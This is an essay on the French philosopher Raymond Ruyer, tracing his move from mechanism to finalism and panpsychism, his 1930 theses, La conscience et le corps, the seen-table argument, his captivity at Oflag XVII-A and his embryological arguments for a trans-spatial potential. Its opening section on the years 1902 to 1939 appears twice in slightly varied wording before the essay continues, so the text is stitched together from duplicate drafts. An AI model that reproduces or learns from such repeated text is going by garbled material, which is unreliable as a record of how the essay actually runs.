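# Raymond Ruyer: his career and main books

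## Training, the doctoral theses and La conscience et le corps (1902–1939)

Raymond Ruyer (1902–1987) was a French philosopher of biology and mind who taught for most of his career at the University of Nancy, in Lorraine. He first defended mechanism, the view that everything happens through parts acting on neighbouring parts, as in a clock, but came to defend finalism, the view that living things act and develop towards ends, and panpsychism, the view that some form of mind or subjectivity belongs to all basic beings and not only to animals with brains. He wrote more than twenty books, most of them removed from the Paris debates of the time, and all were out of print by the end of the century. Smith (2017), in *Raymond Ruyer and the Metaphysics of Absolute Forms*, lists Georges Canguilhem, Gilbert Simondon and Gilles Deleuze among the philosophers he influenced, and counts Deleuze's frequent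 references to him as a main cause of the revival of interest in his work. Presses Universitaires de France reissued *Néo-finalisme* (1952), which many consider his masterwork, in 2012, and an English translation followed in 2016. Vaillant, in *Raymond Ruyer, l’impatience métaphysique*, points out that his panpsychism also anticipated much of the current debate about where consciousness fits in nature.

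### School, examinations and first posts

Ruyer was born on 13 January 1902 in Plainfaing, a small place at the foot of the Vosges mountains. According to Odi Philosophy's *Raymond Ruyer (1902–1987) French Philosopher*, he had learned Greek and Latin by the age of fifteen. After preparing at the lycée Lakanal, near Paris, he came first in the 1921 entrance competition for the École normale supérieure, the Paris school that has trained a large share of France's academics.

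In 1924 he passed the agrégation in philosophy. Smith says he ranked first in that too, but doesn't cite the official list. The agrégation is a competitive examination for recruiting teachers, and candidates do not submit a thesis for it, so some reference entries cannot be right when they state that Ruyer passed it "with a thesis" on the phenomenology of knowledge. He submitted two theses for his doctorate six years later.

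His first job, in 1924, was at a lycée in Saint-Brieuc, Brittany. About ten years later, according to Odi Philosophy, he took a university post in Nancy, close to where he had grown up. He became a professor there after the war.

Ruyer did not remember the École fondly. Carbou, a former student and open admirer, quotes the memoirs Ruyer published in 1985 in his doctoral thesis, *La critique sociale de Raymond Ruyer*. Ruyer wrote that the school had been little more than a free hotel and restaurant to him. He thought Léon Brunschvicg, the idealist philosopher who taught him there, had Einstein "all wrong". In his account, the sociologists carried on Durkheim's work and ignored Max Weber and Pareto, the psychologists seemed not to have heard of Freud, and Georges Dumas gave amusing lectures in pseudo-scientific psychology. Ruyer was eighty-three and had disagreed with Parisian philosophy for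 half a century, so these recollections call for some caution. But he had already argued the complaint about Brunschvicg and Einstein at length in his main thesis in 1930.

Ruyer found what he valued from those years outside the lecture room, in two authors who remained important to him for life. In the school library, he discovered on his own Antoine Augustin Cournot (1801–1877), a mathematician who pioneered mathematical economics and, late in life, wrote philosophy based on the sciences of his day. A roommate had bought *Erewhon*, a satirical novel by the English writer Samuel Butler, which led Ruyer to Butler's other books.

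Ruyer took from Cournot an opposition between the organic and the rational. On this view, a society is partly like a living thing, with its languages, religions and customs, and partly like a machine that people can measure and adjust. He took ideas about life from Butler, an opponent of Darwin who treated heredity in *Life and Habit* (1878) as a kind of memory passed down from one generation to the next. Butler also remarked that an amoeba, a single-celled animal without organs, has more mind in proportion to its bodily organisation than a person has. Ruyer quoted this remark in a 1938 article, though it would have fitted poorly with his philosophy in 1930.

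### The theses of 1930

In his main thesis, *Esquisse d'une philosophie de la structure* ("Sketch of a philosophy of structure"), Ruyer argued that being is "spatio-temporal structure and nothing else", as he later put it in a line that Carbou quotes. On this view, a tree is a system of curves and twists in space-time, and a person's conscious image of the tree is another such system, produced in the cortex. Knowing the tree consists in the correspondence of the second structure to the first, and science consists in improving that correspondence.

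Ruyer called this mechanism, but he meant a mechanism revised in light of relativity. In classical mechanics, pieces of matter push one another about in a space that is independent of them. Einstein identified gravitation with inertia, so a falling stone needs no force to pull it down. It follows its world line, its path through a single four-dimensional continuum of space and time whose elements are events rather than bits of matter. Fruteau de Laclos (2017), in *Comment Ruyer est devenu Ruyer*, explains that relativity attracted Ruyer because its universe seemed to have a unity of form that also contained its own movement, which the old picture of homogeneous bricks lacked.

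Brunschvicg and the philosopher of science Émile Meyerson both held that the mind supplies form, but they disagreed about whether the mind ever reaches anything else. Brunschvicg thought that it deals only with phenomena and that there is no hidden thing behind them. Meyerson thought that nature resists our attempts to make it intelligible, and he called this resistance "the irrational". Ruyer thought the whole dispute came from starting in the wrong place, because anyone who starts from the mind will have trouble reaching anything outside it. He started from form, which he took to be the real thing, already there before consciousness receives a copy of it.

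Gagnon (2016), in *La métaphysique de Raymond Ruyer dans son rapport à la théologie naturelle*, describes Ruyer's resulting position as a physicalism, in the sense that nothing escapes the methods of science. Geometrical and mechanical form is enough to describe everything, including mental states and religious ideas. In this view, metaphysics answers questions that interest only human beings. The only obstacle to building a conscious automaton is that some of the connections in a living brain are still unknown, and an automaton that reproduced them all would be fully conscious.

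Ruyer's shorter, complementary thesis, *L'Humanité de l'avenir d'après Cournot* ("The humanity of the future according to Cournot"), set out the three phases of Cournot's forecast for the human race: a prehistoric phase governed by instinct, a historical phase of wars, dynasties and great men, and a final phase in which administration replaces politics and history shrinks to an official gazette of regulations, statistics and appointments. Ruyer described this in thermodynamic terms, with the entropy of humanity rising as differences level out, and he thought the United States had gone furthest in this direction. He half accepted the forecast, but thought people would find it harder than Cournot supposed to do without a political power that was also a spiritual one.

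The main thesis treats consciousness as one structure matching another, and its obvious weakness is that it does not explain why only some matches come with an experience. A photograph of a tree also matches the tree feature by feature, but nobody thinks the photograph sees anything. Ruyer worked on this problem for the next seven years, mostly in articles, and it led him to reverse his philosophy.

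### Materialism the other way round

The result was *La conscience et le corps* ("Consciousness and the body"), published in 1937. Vaillant describes the move as turning materialism over and dates its start to 1933, when Ruyer published an article on what was living and what was dead in materialism.

Ruyer argues that an outside observer who examines a brain, with the naked eye or with instruments, sees a structure of tissues, cells and currents spread out in space. It would be odd if the brain were nothing more than this appearance, and in this one case we know that it isn't, since each of us is such a being and knows the other side directly. He concludes that consciousness and brain are one thing known in two ways, and that the brain is how a consciousness appears to an outside observer. As he wrote, "The soul is the form 'in itself' of what is observed as body".

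Ruyer thought materialists reversed the order when they asked how matter in a certain arrangement produces experience. "Matter in a certain arrangement" is, for him, already a description from outside, an abstraction that scientists need for their work and then mistake for the thing itself. Gagnon quotes a 1934 article in which Ruyer called classical materialism exactly as absurd as the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the mere concept of God. Both try to derive something real from something abstract. Ruyer added that subjectivity doesn't need to be constructed, since it is only another name for being.

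Ruyer used the same move to reject older theories in which an immaterial mind steers the body by triggering a physical process. The nineteenth-century mathematicians Saint-Venant and Boussinesq had looked for ways to reduce the triggering energy towards zero, so that a mind could act without breaking the laws of physics. Ruyer saw no need for a trigger, because he held that there is no mind separate from the body to set it off.

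Fruteau de Laclos compares this with the work of Jean-Paul Sartre, who was writing about consciousness in the same years. Both men refused to equate consciousness with reflection, in which the mind examines itself. For Sartre, to be aware of a tree is to be out there with the tree, not to form a picture of it and then inspect the picture. But Sartre took from Husserl's phenomenology a way of discussing consciousness that left out the nervous system, while Ruyer addressed it directly. Ruyer was content to identify consciousness with the brain because he thought the mental would absorb the physiological, not the reverse.

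### The seen table

All of this depends on what consciousness is like from the inside. Ruyer's favourite example was the visual field, which he set out in 1937 and reworked in *Néo-finalisme* (1952).

A table top, as a physical surface, consists of parts lying side by side, and its left edge has no access to its right edge. According to ordinary optics, someone can see the whole surface only if their eye is at a distance from it, in a dimension that the surface itself does not have.

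The seen table, the coloured expanse that the viewer has when looking, has a left edge and a right edge, as the wooden table does. For Ruyer, the whole of it is present at once, without a second eye to take it in. A second eye inside the head, looking at the seen table as the first eye looked at the wooden one, would have its own visual field, which would require a third eye, then a fourth, and so on. Since people do see tables, the series must stop somewhere, and Ruyer saw no reason to add even the second eye.

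On this account, the viewer's consciousness extends exactly as far as what enters the field, and does not view it from an extra, spiritual dimension. The two edges are in different places but present together, without the viewer having to travel between them or one edge having to act on the other through the parts in between. In the translation that Odi Philosophy quotes, Ruyer wrote, "I am simultaneously in all the locations of my visual field".

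Ruyer used the term *survol absolu*, translated as "absolute survey", for a field's immediate presence to itself as a whole. *Survol* ordinarily means flying over something, but *absolu* means here that no observer stands outside the field. Reflection, as when someone steps back and thinks "I am now looking at a table", comes later and grows out of a field that was already conscious.

The example seems to me decisive against the inner spectator, in the sense that a theory of vision that ends with someone watching a screen has explained nothing. It also raises a real question for the mechanist. A chain of neighbouring parts, each acting on the next, can carry a signal from one side of a table to the other, but it is not obvious where in the chain the two sides would be present together.

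## Training, the doctoral theses and La conscience et le corps (1902–1939)

Raymond Ruyer (1902–1987) was a French philosopher of biology and mind who taught for most of his career at the University of Nancy, in Lorraine. He first defended mechanism, the view that everything happens through parts acting on neighbouring parts, as in a clock. He later came to defend finalism, the view that living things act and develop towards ends, and panpsychism, the view that all basic beings, not only animals with brains, have some form of mind or subjectivity. He wrote more than twenty books, most of them far removed from the debates then current in Paris, and all were out of print by the end of the century. Much of the present interest in him comes through better-known philosophers who read him. Smith (2017), in *Raymond Ruyer and the Metaphysics of Absolute Forms*, lists Georges Canguilhem, Gilbert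 Simondon and Gilles Deleuze among those he influenced, and counts Deleuze's frequent references to him as a main cause of the revival. Presses Universitaires de France reissued *Néo-finalisme* (1952), which many consider his masterwork, in 2012, and an English translation followed in 2016. Ruyer is also worth reading because, as Vaillant points out in *Raymond Ruyer, l’impatience métaphysique*, his panpsychism anticipated much of the current debate about where consciousness fits in nature.

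### School, examinations and first posts

Ruyer was born on 13 January 1902 in Plainfaing, a small place at the foot of the Vosges mountains. According to Odi Philosophy's *Raymond Ruyer (1902–1987) French Philosopher*, he had learned Greek and Latin by fifteen. He studied at the lycée Lakanal, near Paris, and in 1921 came first in the entrance competition for the École normale supérieure, the Paris school that has trained a large share of France's academics.

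In 1924 Ruyer passed the agrégation in philosophy. According to Smith, he again came first, though Smith does not cite the official list. Some reference entries wrongly state that he passed the agrégation "with a thesis" on the phenomenology of knowledge. The agrégation is a competitive examination for recruiting teachers, and candidates do not submit a thesis. Ruyer's two theses were for his doctorate, six years later.

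His first job was at a lycée in Saint-Brieuc, in Brittany, in 1924. About ten years later, according to Odi Philosophy, he took up a university post in Nancy, in his home region. He became a professor there after the war.

Ruyer did not remember the École fondly. *La critique sociale de Raymond Ruyer*, a doctoral thesis by Carbou, a former student and open admirer, quotes the memoirs Ruyer published in 1985. He recalled the school as little more than a free hotel and restaurant. He thought that Léon Brunschvicg, the idealist philosopher who taught him there, had completely misunderstood Einstein. In his account, the sociologists carried on Durkheim's work and ignored Max Weber and Pareto, the psychologists seemed not to have heard of Freud, and Georges Dumas gave amusing lectures in pseudo-scientific psychology. Ruyer was eighty-three and had disagreed with Parisian philosophy for half a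 century, so these recollections should be read with some caution. But his quarrel with Brunschvicg dates back to at least 1930, when he pursued it at length in his main thesis.

The discoveries Ruyer valued from those years came outside the lecture room. On his own in the school library, he came across Antoine Augustin Cournot (1801–1877), a mathematician who pioneered mathematical economics and, late in life, wrote philosophy based on the sciences of his day. A roommate's copy of *Erewhon*, a satirical novel by the English writer Samuel Butler, led Ruyer to Butler's other books. Both authors remained important to him for the rest of his life.

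Ruyer took from Cournot an opposition between the organic and the rational, by which a society is partly like a living thing and partly like a machine that people can measure and adjust. He took ideas about life itself from Butler, an opponent of Darwin, whose *Life and Habit* (1878) treated heredity as a kind of memory that each generation hands to the next. Butler also remarked that from human beings down to the amoeba, a single-celled animal without organs, bodily organisation declines faster than mind, so the amoeba has more mind in proportion to its body than a person has. Ruyer quoted this remark in a 1938 article, though his philosophy of 1930 could hardly accommodate it.

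### The theses of 1930

The central claim of Ruyer's main thesis, *Esquisse d'une philosophie de la structure* ("Sketch of a philosophy of structure"), is that being is "spatio-temporal structure and nothing else" (quoted by Carbou). On this view, a tree is a system of curves and twists in space-time, and a person's conscious image of the tree, made possible by the cortex, is another. Knowing the tree means that the second structure corresponds to the first, and science consists in improving that correspondence.

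Ruyer considered this a form of mechanism, but one he had revised using ideas from relativity. In classical mechanics, pieces of matter push one another about in a space that is unaffected by them. Einstein identified gravitation with inertia, so a falling stone needs no force to pull it down. It follows its world line, its path through a single four-dimensional continuum of space and time whose elements are events rather than bits of matter. Fruteau de Laclos (2017), in *Comment Ruyer est devenu Ruyer*, explains that relativity attracted Ruyer because its universe seemed to have a unity of form that also contained its own movement, which the older universe of homogeneous bricks of matter lacked.

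Brunschvicg and the philosopher of science Émile Meyerson both thought that the mind supplies the form, but they disagreed about whether the mind ever reaches anything else. Brunschvicg thought that the mind deals only with phenomena and that nothing is hidden behind them. Meyerson thought that nature resists our attempts to make it intelligible, and he called this resistance "the irrational". Ruyer thought both men began in the wrong place, because anyone who starts inside the mind will have trouble getting out. He started with form instead. He held that form is the real thing and is already there, and that consciousness receives a copy of it.

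Gagnon (2016), in *La métaphysique de Raymond Ruyer dans son rapport à la théologie naturelle*, describes Ruyer's resulting position as a physicalism, in the sense that nothing escapes the methods of science. On this view, geometrical and mechanical form is enough to describe everything, including mental states and religious ideas, and metaphysics answers questions that interest only human beings. Nobody can build a conscious automaton only because some of the connections are still unknown, and reproducing them all would reproduce the phenomenon in full.

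Ruyer's shorter, complementary thesis, *L'Humanité de l'avenir d'après Cournot* ("The humanity of the future according to Cournot"), dealt with Cournot's forecast for the human race. It set out three phases: a prehistoric one ruled by instinct, a historical one of wars, dynasties and great men, and a final one in which administration replaces politics and history shrinks to an official gazette of regulations, statistics and appointments. Ruyer described the process in thermodynamic terms, with humanity's entropy rising as differences level out, and he thought the United States had gone furthest in this direction. He half accepted the forecast, but thought people would find it harder than Cournot supposed to do without a political power that was also a spiritual one.

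The main thesis has an obvious weakness. A photograph of a tree matches the tree feature by feature, but nobody thinks the photograph sees anything. If consciousness is one structure matching another, something still has to explain why some matches come with experience and others do not. Ruyer worked on the nature of subjectivity for the next seven years, often in articles, and this work reversed his philosophical position.

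### Materialism the other way round

The result was *La conscience et le corps* ("Consciousness and the body"), published in 1937. Vaillant describes the move as turning materialism over, and dates the start of this effort to 1933, when Ruyer published an article on what was living and what was dead in the doctrine.

Ruyer argues that consciousness and the brain are one thing known in two ways. Someone who examines a brain finds a structure of tissues, cells and currents, spread out in space and outside the observer. It would be odd if the brain were only what it looks like to someone else, and in this one case people know that it is more, because each of them is such a being and knows its other side directly. The brain is therefore how a consciousness looks to an outside observer or, in Ruyer's formula, the soul is the form "in itself" of what others observe as a body.

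Ruyer thought materialists had the order backwards when they asked how matter in a certain arrangement produces experience. For him, "matter in a certain arrangement" is already a description from outside, an abstraction that scientists need for their work and then mistake for the thing itself. Gagnon quotes a 1934 article in which Ruyer called classical materialism exactly as absurd as the ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence from the mere concept of God. Both try to derive something real from something abstract. Ruyer added that subjectivity does not need to be constructed, since it is only another name for being.

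Ruyer used the same argument to reject an older family of theories, in which an immaterial mind steers the body by triggering a physical process. The nineteenth-century mathematicians Saint-Venant and Boussinesq had explored solutions of this kind in which the triggering energy approached zero. Ruyer thought no trigger was needed because, in his view, there is no mind separate from the body to act on it.

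Fruteau de Laclos compares Ruyer with Jean-Paul Sartre, who was working on consciousness in the same years. Both refused to equate consciousness with reflection, the mind's turning back to look at itself. For Sartre, to be aware of a tree is to be out there with the tree, without first forming a picture of it and inspecting the picture. But Sartre took from Husserl's phenomenology a way to discuss consciousness without the nervous system, while Ruyer addressed the nervous system directly. He was content to identify consciousness with the brain because he thought the mental would absorb the physiological, not the reverse.

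### The seen table

All of this depends on what consciousness is like from the inside. Ruyer's favourite example was the visual field, which he presented in 1937 and returned to in *Néo-finalisme* (1952).

A table top, as a physical surface, consists of parts lying side by side, and its left edge has no access to its right edge. According to ordinary optics, someone looking at the table can take in the whole top only if their eye is at a distance from it, in a dimension that the surface itself does not have.

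The seen table, the coloured expanse that the viewer has when looking at the wooden one, also has a left edge and a right edge. Ruyer held that this whole expanse is present all at once, without a second eye inside the head to look at it as the first eye looks at the wooden table. A second eye would have its own visual field, which would require a third eye, and so on without end. People do see tables, so the series would have to stop somewhere, and Ruyer saw no reason to posit even the second eye.

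On this account, the viewer's consciousness extends exactly as far as what enters the visual field. It does not hover over the field from an extra, spiritual dimension. The two edges remain in different places, yet both are present at once, without the viewer having to travel from one to the other. In the translation that Odi Philosophy quotes, Ruyer wrote, "I am simultaneously in all the locations of my visual field."

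He called this *survol absolu*, which translators render as "absolute survey". The term refers to a field's immediate presence to itself as a whole. *Survol* is the ordinary French word for flying over something, but *absolu* here means that no observer stands outside the field. Reflection, as when somebody steps back and thinks "I am now looking at a table", comes later and grows out of a field that was already conscious.

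The example is decisive against the inner spectator, since a theory of vision that ends with someone watching a screen has not explained vision. It also raises a question for the mechanist, because a chain of neighbouring parts, each acting on the next, can carry a signal from one side of a table to the other, but it is not obvious where in the chain the two sides would be present together.

The rest of Ruyer's argument is less secure. Human eyes resolve fine detail only near the centre of gaze and move several times a second, so "all at once" describes how the table looks, not how the information arrives. Ruyer could answer that his subject is how the table looks. He would then need a further step to get from that to a piece of tissue, and the visual field alone does not supply it.

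Ruyer did argue for that step separately, against the neorealists, who held that in perception consciousness is located where the object is. An extinct star whose light is still arriving is a problem for them, because the object is no longer there. Ruyer put sensations in the head, in a highly organised portion of space, and concluded that this organised space itself does the knowing. Gagnon observes that this commits him to the local and the non-local at once. The field is inside the skull, yet the perceiver meets no edges to it and does not have to scan it bit by bit. Ruyer has not shown how cells in different places come to have that sort of unity. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga thinks the unity is a by-product of many independent modules. If he is right, the example describes an effect of the brain's workings and reveals nothing about what brains are. Gagnon, who is closer to Ruyer,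 disputes that Gazzaniga's view is a finding of hard science, but he also notes that the philosopher Michel Bitbol examined Ruyer's case in 2014 and rejected it.

Ruyer's largest inference is from the brain to everything else. Each viewer has only their own visual field as evidence, and nobody has experienced an amoeba's. Gagnon argues that Ruyer extends a lived experience to the rest of nature without quite saying so, and ends up psychologising the cosmos when he claims to be putting consciousness back into matter. This criticism seems fair. The table example shows at most that absolute survey occurs somewhere in nature.

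### Is a brick conscious?

In 1930 Ruyer had held that every consciousness is a structure. By 1937, as Fruteau de Laclos puts it, he had discovered that every structure is a consciousness. If a structure is what a subject looks like from outside, then brains are not special, and an elephant or a sycamore must have an inside too. Vaillant notes that the same must be true of a stick or a brick. It is hard to say what a brick's subjectivity would consist in, or whether breaking the brick in two would turn one subject into two.

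Ruyer answered by distinguishing true forms, which hold themselves together as units, from aggregates, which have no unity of their own. Atoms, molecules, cells and organisms are true forms, while sand heaps, clouds and bricks are aggregates. A brick's molecules have some kind of subjectivity but the brick has none, much as a crowd in a station contains several hundred minds without having one itself. Machines are also aggregates, because the organisation of a bicycle or a radar set comes from its builder.

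Ruyer thought Descartes had drawn the line in the wrong place by separating the human soul from the whole world of bodies. He separated individuals from aggregates instead. This division cuts across the usual one between living and lifeless things, since it classes atoms with human beings as individuals, and mountains as aggregates. It also let him keep most of what he had believed in 1930. He still held that mechanism is true of aggregates, because the bodies of classical physics are statistical crowds of particles, which do behave by push and contact. But he thought that mechanism fails for the individuals that make up the crowd, and that quantum physics had already shown this.

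Ruyer's distinction is hard to apply, because a thing's shape does not show whether it is an aggregate. Smith repeats Ruyer's later observation that a nebula, a soap bubble, a metal ball and an amoeba at rest can all look round, though quite different bonds hold each of them together. Those bonds are harder to observe than outlines. The distinction also raises a problem about automatons. According to Gagnon, Ruyer still held at the time of *La conscience et le corps* that anyone who rebuilt all the connections of a living brain would have made a conscious being, but a machine is an aggregate. Both can be true only if the rebuilt brain would have bonds of a kind that no bicycle has, and the distinction alone does not establish at what point an assembly of parts would acquire them.

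Gagnon (2017), in *Ruyer and Simondon on Technological Inventiveness and Form Outlasting Its Medium*, shows that Ruyer later reversed some of the conclusions of his second thesis. He came to hold that living things cannot simply give way to the statistical, mechanical order Cournot forecast, because a statistical order depends on the true forms that make it up.

Ruyer knew that if atoms and amoebas are conscious, the word "conscious" can no longer have its usual meaning, so he separated primary from secondary consciousness. Primary consciousness is the self-forming activity of any true form, such as an amoeba keeping its shape or a tissue growing. Secondary consciousness depends on a brain and is what most people mean by the word. Ruyer thought that an amoeba's activity is present to itself as the seen table is, without an observer, but not that the amoeba has opinions or sees its surroundings.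 Because even "primary consciousness" invites misunderstanding, he tried other names in 1937, including "absolute surfaces" and "self-subjectivities".

A true form keeps or builds its own shape, so Ruyer was left to explain how an embryo builds a shape it does not yet have. In 1937 he still wanted to explain everything by what actually exists in space at present, but the adult animal's shape does not yet exist anywhere in the egg. He was already turning to living things for an answer, in a 1938 lecture and a 1939 article, when the army mobilised him.

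## The prison camp and the biological books (1940–1952)

German forces captured Ruyer in 1940 and sent him to Oflag XVII-A, a camp for mostly French officers at Edelbach in north-eastern Austria. He drafted three books there and attended lectures on embryology. The problem of the embryo, which he had been thinking about before the war, became the centre of his philosophy.

### Oflag XVII-A

Sigmund, Michor and Sigmund (2005), in *Leray in Edelbach*, put the camp's population at about 5,000. Two hundred men shared each barrack, with one toilet and eight washbasins, and officers could shower twice a month. The prisoners nevertheless ran a "university in captivity", with classes in Barrack 19 from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Almost 500 of them earned degrees, which the French authorities confirmed after the war. The rector was Jean Leray, a mathematician who had been a professor at Nancy. Courses included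 law, Arabic and horse breeding, and Vaillant also lists the vulcanisation of rubber and mimicry in marine animals.

In 1941 Ruyer gave his fellow prisoners a lecture called "L'esprit philosophique" ("The philosophical spirit"). He described the philosopher as someone who takes an interest in everything, and the metaphysician as someone who takes an interest in the Whole. He admitted that nobody could be competent in every science any longer, but said philosophers had to act as if they were, much as political leaders do, because giving up on the unity of the human mind would be disastrous. According to Progressive Geographies' *Books written by French professors while prisoners of war* (2025), the lecture was published after the war in a volume of thirteen lectures from the camp, and a journal reprinted it in 2013.

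Étienne Wolff (1904–1996), an embryologist from Strasbourg, taught biology. He produced malformed embryos in the laboratory to learn how normal ones develop. Fellow prisoners remembered him as a driving force behind the university, but he had to stay in the background because he was Jewish. Progressive Geographies' *Étienne Wolff and the biology of monsters* (2025) describes two books that he wrote from his camp courses, one on malformations and one on changes of sex. He had no laboratory and relied mainly on memory.

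In the preface to *Éléments de psycho-biologie*, Ruyer thanked Wolff and others in what he called the camp's "biological circle". He also thanked François Ellenberger, a geologist who had only the rocks in the prison yard to study and had turned to observing his own mind. In February 1944, while in the camp, Ellenberger finished a book on memory, which Ruyer reviewed in 1949. Ruyer later used a kind of memory to explain how embryos develop, so his conversations with Ellenberger may have mattered to him, in addition to Wolff's lectures.

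Sources disagree about when Ruyer's captivity ended. Odi Philosophy gives four years in the camp, which implies 1944, and some reference entries give that year. Carbou gives 1940 to 1945, and Fruteau de Laclos gives five years. 1945 is more likely. The guards marched the remaining prisoners out of Edelbach on 17 April 1945, as the Red Army approached. They had already moved many others, including Wolff, whom they sent to a camp at Lübeck in 1944, so Ruyer could have left Edelbach that year and remained a prisoner elsewhere.

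### Three manuscripts

Ruyer worked on the first of his camp manuscripts, which he called *Le Psychisme et la Vie* ("Mind and life"), from 1942 to 1944. Presses Universitaires de France published it in 1946 but imposed a drier title, *Éléments de psycho-biologie* ("Elements of psychobiology").

A short text on values became *Le Monde des valeurs* ("The world of values"). La Deleuziana's *Bibliografia di e su Raymond Ruyer* dates it to 1946, but Fruteau de Laclos and Progressive Geographies both give 1948. Ruyer argued that values such as beauty, truth and usefulness exist whether or not anyone wants them to. Like the German philosopher Max Scheler, he compared the sense of values to the sense of colour, arguing that people perceive both rather than invent them. Vaillant finds the descriptions gifted but complains that Ruyer is often vague about how values exist.

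The third manuscript, a "treatise on metaphysics", appeared in 1952 as *Néo-finalisme*. In it Ruyer turned the biology of the *Éléments* into a general system in which every true individual, from a molecule to a person, works to realise some form or value. The book was reissued in 2012 and was on the syllabus of the philosophy agrégation in 2014. Alyosha Edlebi's English translation, *Neofinalism*, was published in 2016.

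### Did Wolff turn him towards biology?

According to Progressive Geographies, the historian Isabel Gabel considers the meeting with Wolff fundamental to Ruyer's philosophy. Fruteau de Laclos thinks it would be a mistake to infer an influence from Ruyer's presence at the camp's biology classes, because Ruyer had already turned his attention to living things before the war.

His main evidence is "Le 'psychologique' et le 'vital'", a lecture that Ruyer gave to the French Philosophical Society on 26 November 1938. In it, Ruyer described life as a sort of colonisation, in which a mind-like field gains an imperfect hold over physical processes. He saw life as the point where the mental entered the physical, and hardly yet as a domain of its own.

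Ruyer went further in a two-part article of early 1939 on "ascending" and "descending" causality in biology. The builder of a house has its shape in view before laying any stones, so the stones do not explain the shape. Ruyer called this action of the form on its parts descending causality. Once laid, the stones also press on one another and can alter the shape, which is ascending causality. He thought organisms involved both. By the end of the article he was considering a world of potential forms that act on the actual world, though he introduced the idea cautiously, with the phrase "everything happens as if".

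He had also been reading about single-celled animals. Vaillant traces part of his interest to H. S. Jennings, an American zoologist who had watched such creatures respond to an irritant in several different ways. (Researchers at Harvard Medical School replicated Jennings's observations of one species in 2019.)

Ruyer had the question and the outline of an answer by the spring of 1939, so Wolff did not convert him to biology. But Fruteau de Laclos grants that the embryology lessons in the camp finished convincing Ruyer, and that his analysis of embryos became more precise only in the 1946 book. That precision mattered a good deal to his argument because an embryo, unlike a house, has no builder who can keep its shape in mind, and Ruyer needed to know in detail what embryos do by themselves.

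### Halved sea urchins and grafted newts

One old answer, held by some followers of Descartes, was that every germ contains a tiny ready-made animal, which contains the germs of its own offspring, and so on. They regarded animals as machines, and a machine runs only when all its parts are in place. Ruyer had long admired Samuel Butler's idea that heredity is memory, but Butler placed that memory in the present physical state of the cells. Ruyer thought this led to the same problem, because a single cell would have to hold the structures of all its descendants.

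In 1891 the German biologist Hans Driesch tested whether each cell of a two-celled embryo contains the parts of only half an animal. If so, each cell should grow into a half-animal when separated from the other. He shook sea-urchin embryos that had just divided into two cells until the cells separated, and surviving cells grew into complete but smaller larvae. The textbook *Experimental Embryology* (1909) treats it as established that experimenters can in some cases divide a germ into parts that each have the potential of the whole.

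Hans Spemann, another German, exchanged patches of tissue in newt embryos. When he swapped future skin and future brain tissue in a young embryo, each patch developed to suit its new position. When he made the same exchange later, each patch kept to its original course, so brain tissue formed in the middle of the skin. In 1924 he and Hilde Mangold reported grafting a small piece of one embryo, from the place where cells begin to move inside, onto the opposite side of another. A second set of body parts, including a spinal cord, grew there, largely from the host's own cells. Spemann called the grafted region the organiser.

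Ruyer used embryologists' terms for the stages of an organ's development. A region of the embryo is first "presumed" to become a certain organ, then "determined", and only later takes on the organ's structure. He described this as a passage from the vague to the particular, in which a region is committed to being a foot, then a left foot, and finally becomes this left foot.

Ruyer reasoned that the part of an embryo that will become a foot cannot already contain the plan of a foot, since a graft can still turn it into something else. The layout of the whole egg cannot be the plan either, because Driesch split the embryo and still got whole animals. Yet development reaches the same adult form from very different starting points, so something must coordinate it. In the *Éléments*, Ruyer concluded that biology needs a "dynamic system of coordination" and that nobody can find one within space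 and time. He therefore placed it outside space and time and called it a trans-spatial potential, by which he meant the theme, or memory, of the species that guides each embryo's growth.

Embryologists were meanwhile finding that quite simple chemicals could set off the formation of organs. Wolff had injected female hormone into young chick embryos, and males had developed into intersex birds. Ruyer did not see such findings as a success for chemistry, because there is far more in an organ than in the substance that starts it off. He compared the substance to a smell that brings back a memory without containing it. He called the substance an "invoker" and held that what it invokes comes from the species.

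### The theme and the notes

Ruyer explained the potential by comparing it with a musical theme. The notes of a melody follow one another, but no note produces the next. The theme governs their order, though no single note fully contains it. Unlike a blueprint, a theme also leaves room for variation. Ruyer wanted this because embryos alter their development after an injury and still reach a recognisable form.

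The biologist Jakob von Uexküll had written that every organism is a melody that sings itself. The philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty accepted the phrase but denied that the organism knows the melody or tries to realise it. He thought the organism was a whole that has meaning for a consciousness that knows it. Reynolds and Roffe, in *Captivated by life*, quote Ruyer's reply that this "distorts the truth completely". Ruyer held that the singer exists before any listener. In his view, a bird sings because it has a tendency to sing, just as it had a tendency as an embryo to form a larynx, and its song continues the process by which it made itself.

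He thought the same continuity ran through human action. Cooking partly digests food and the stomach continues the process, so a kitchen tool extends the work of an organ. Ruyer argued that if using the tool is purposive, growing the organ must be too. The brain cannot be the source of all purpose, because an embryo forms its brain without already having one. He concluded that the brain lets an animal direct at the outside world the same activity that earlier built its body. This is the most attractive part of *Néo-finalisme*, though it depends on treating growth and action as the same kind of thing, which a critic need not accept.

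Fruteau de Laclos explains that Ruyer's potential consists of forms, whereas the "vital impetus" of Henri Bergson, the best-known French philosopher of life in the previous generation, is a force without definite outline. Ruyer held that the adult form goes on existing even if an accident destroys the egg in which it would have developed. He wanted to reverse the title of a 1941 book by the embryologist Albert Dalcq, *The Egg and Its Organising Dynamism*, and speak of the organising dynamism and its egg. Sauvagnargues (2025), in *The Organizing Dynamism and Its Egg*, likes the reversal but objects that it brings back the old rule of the soul over the body in a new setting. When Ruyer defended the trans-spatial before the French Philosophical Society in January 1948, he was very guarded about what it is and how it acts.

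### Signals in place of a plan

The argument's step from "the egg contains no plan" to "nothing in the egg is enough" is doubtful, because a process can end the same way each time without following a plan if its parts respond to one another in regular ways.

The experiments give reason to doubt that step. The first two divisions of a sea-urchin egg run from pole to pole, like cuts through the stem of an apple, so each of the first four cells receives a share of every layer. The next division runs around the equator. When the Swedish embryologist Sven Hörstadius separated upper halves from lower ones in the 1930s, the upper halves failed to form a gut. Driesch had therefore cut the egg's layout lengthwise without destroying it, leaving each piece with a sample of the whole. Even the 1909 textbook, which rejects the idea that the germ contains a separate unit for each inherited trait, reports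 that specific substances in the egg are needed to form the main organs.

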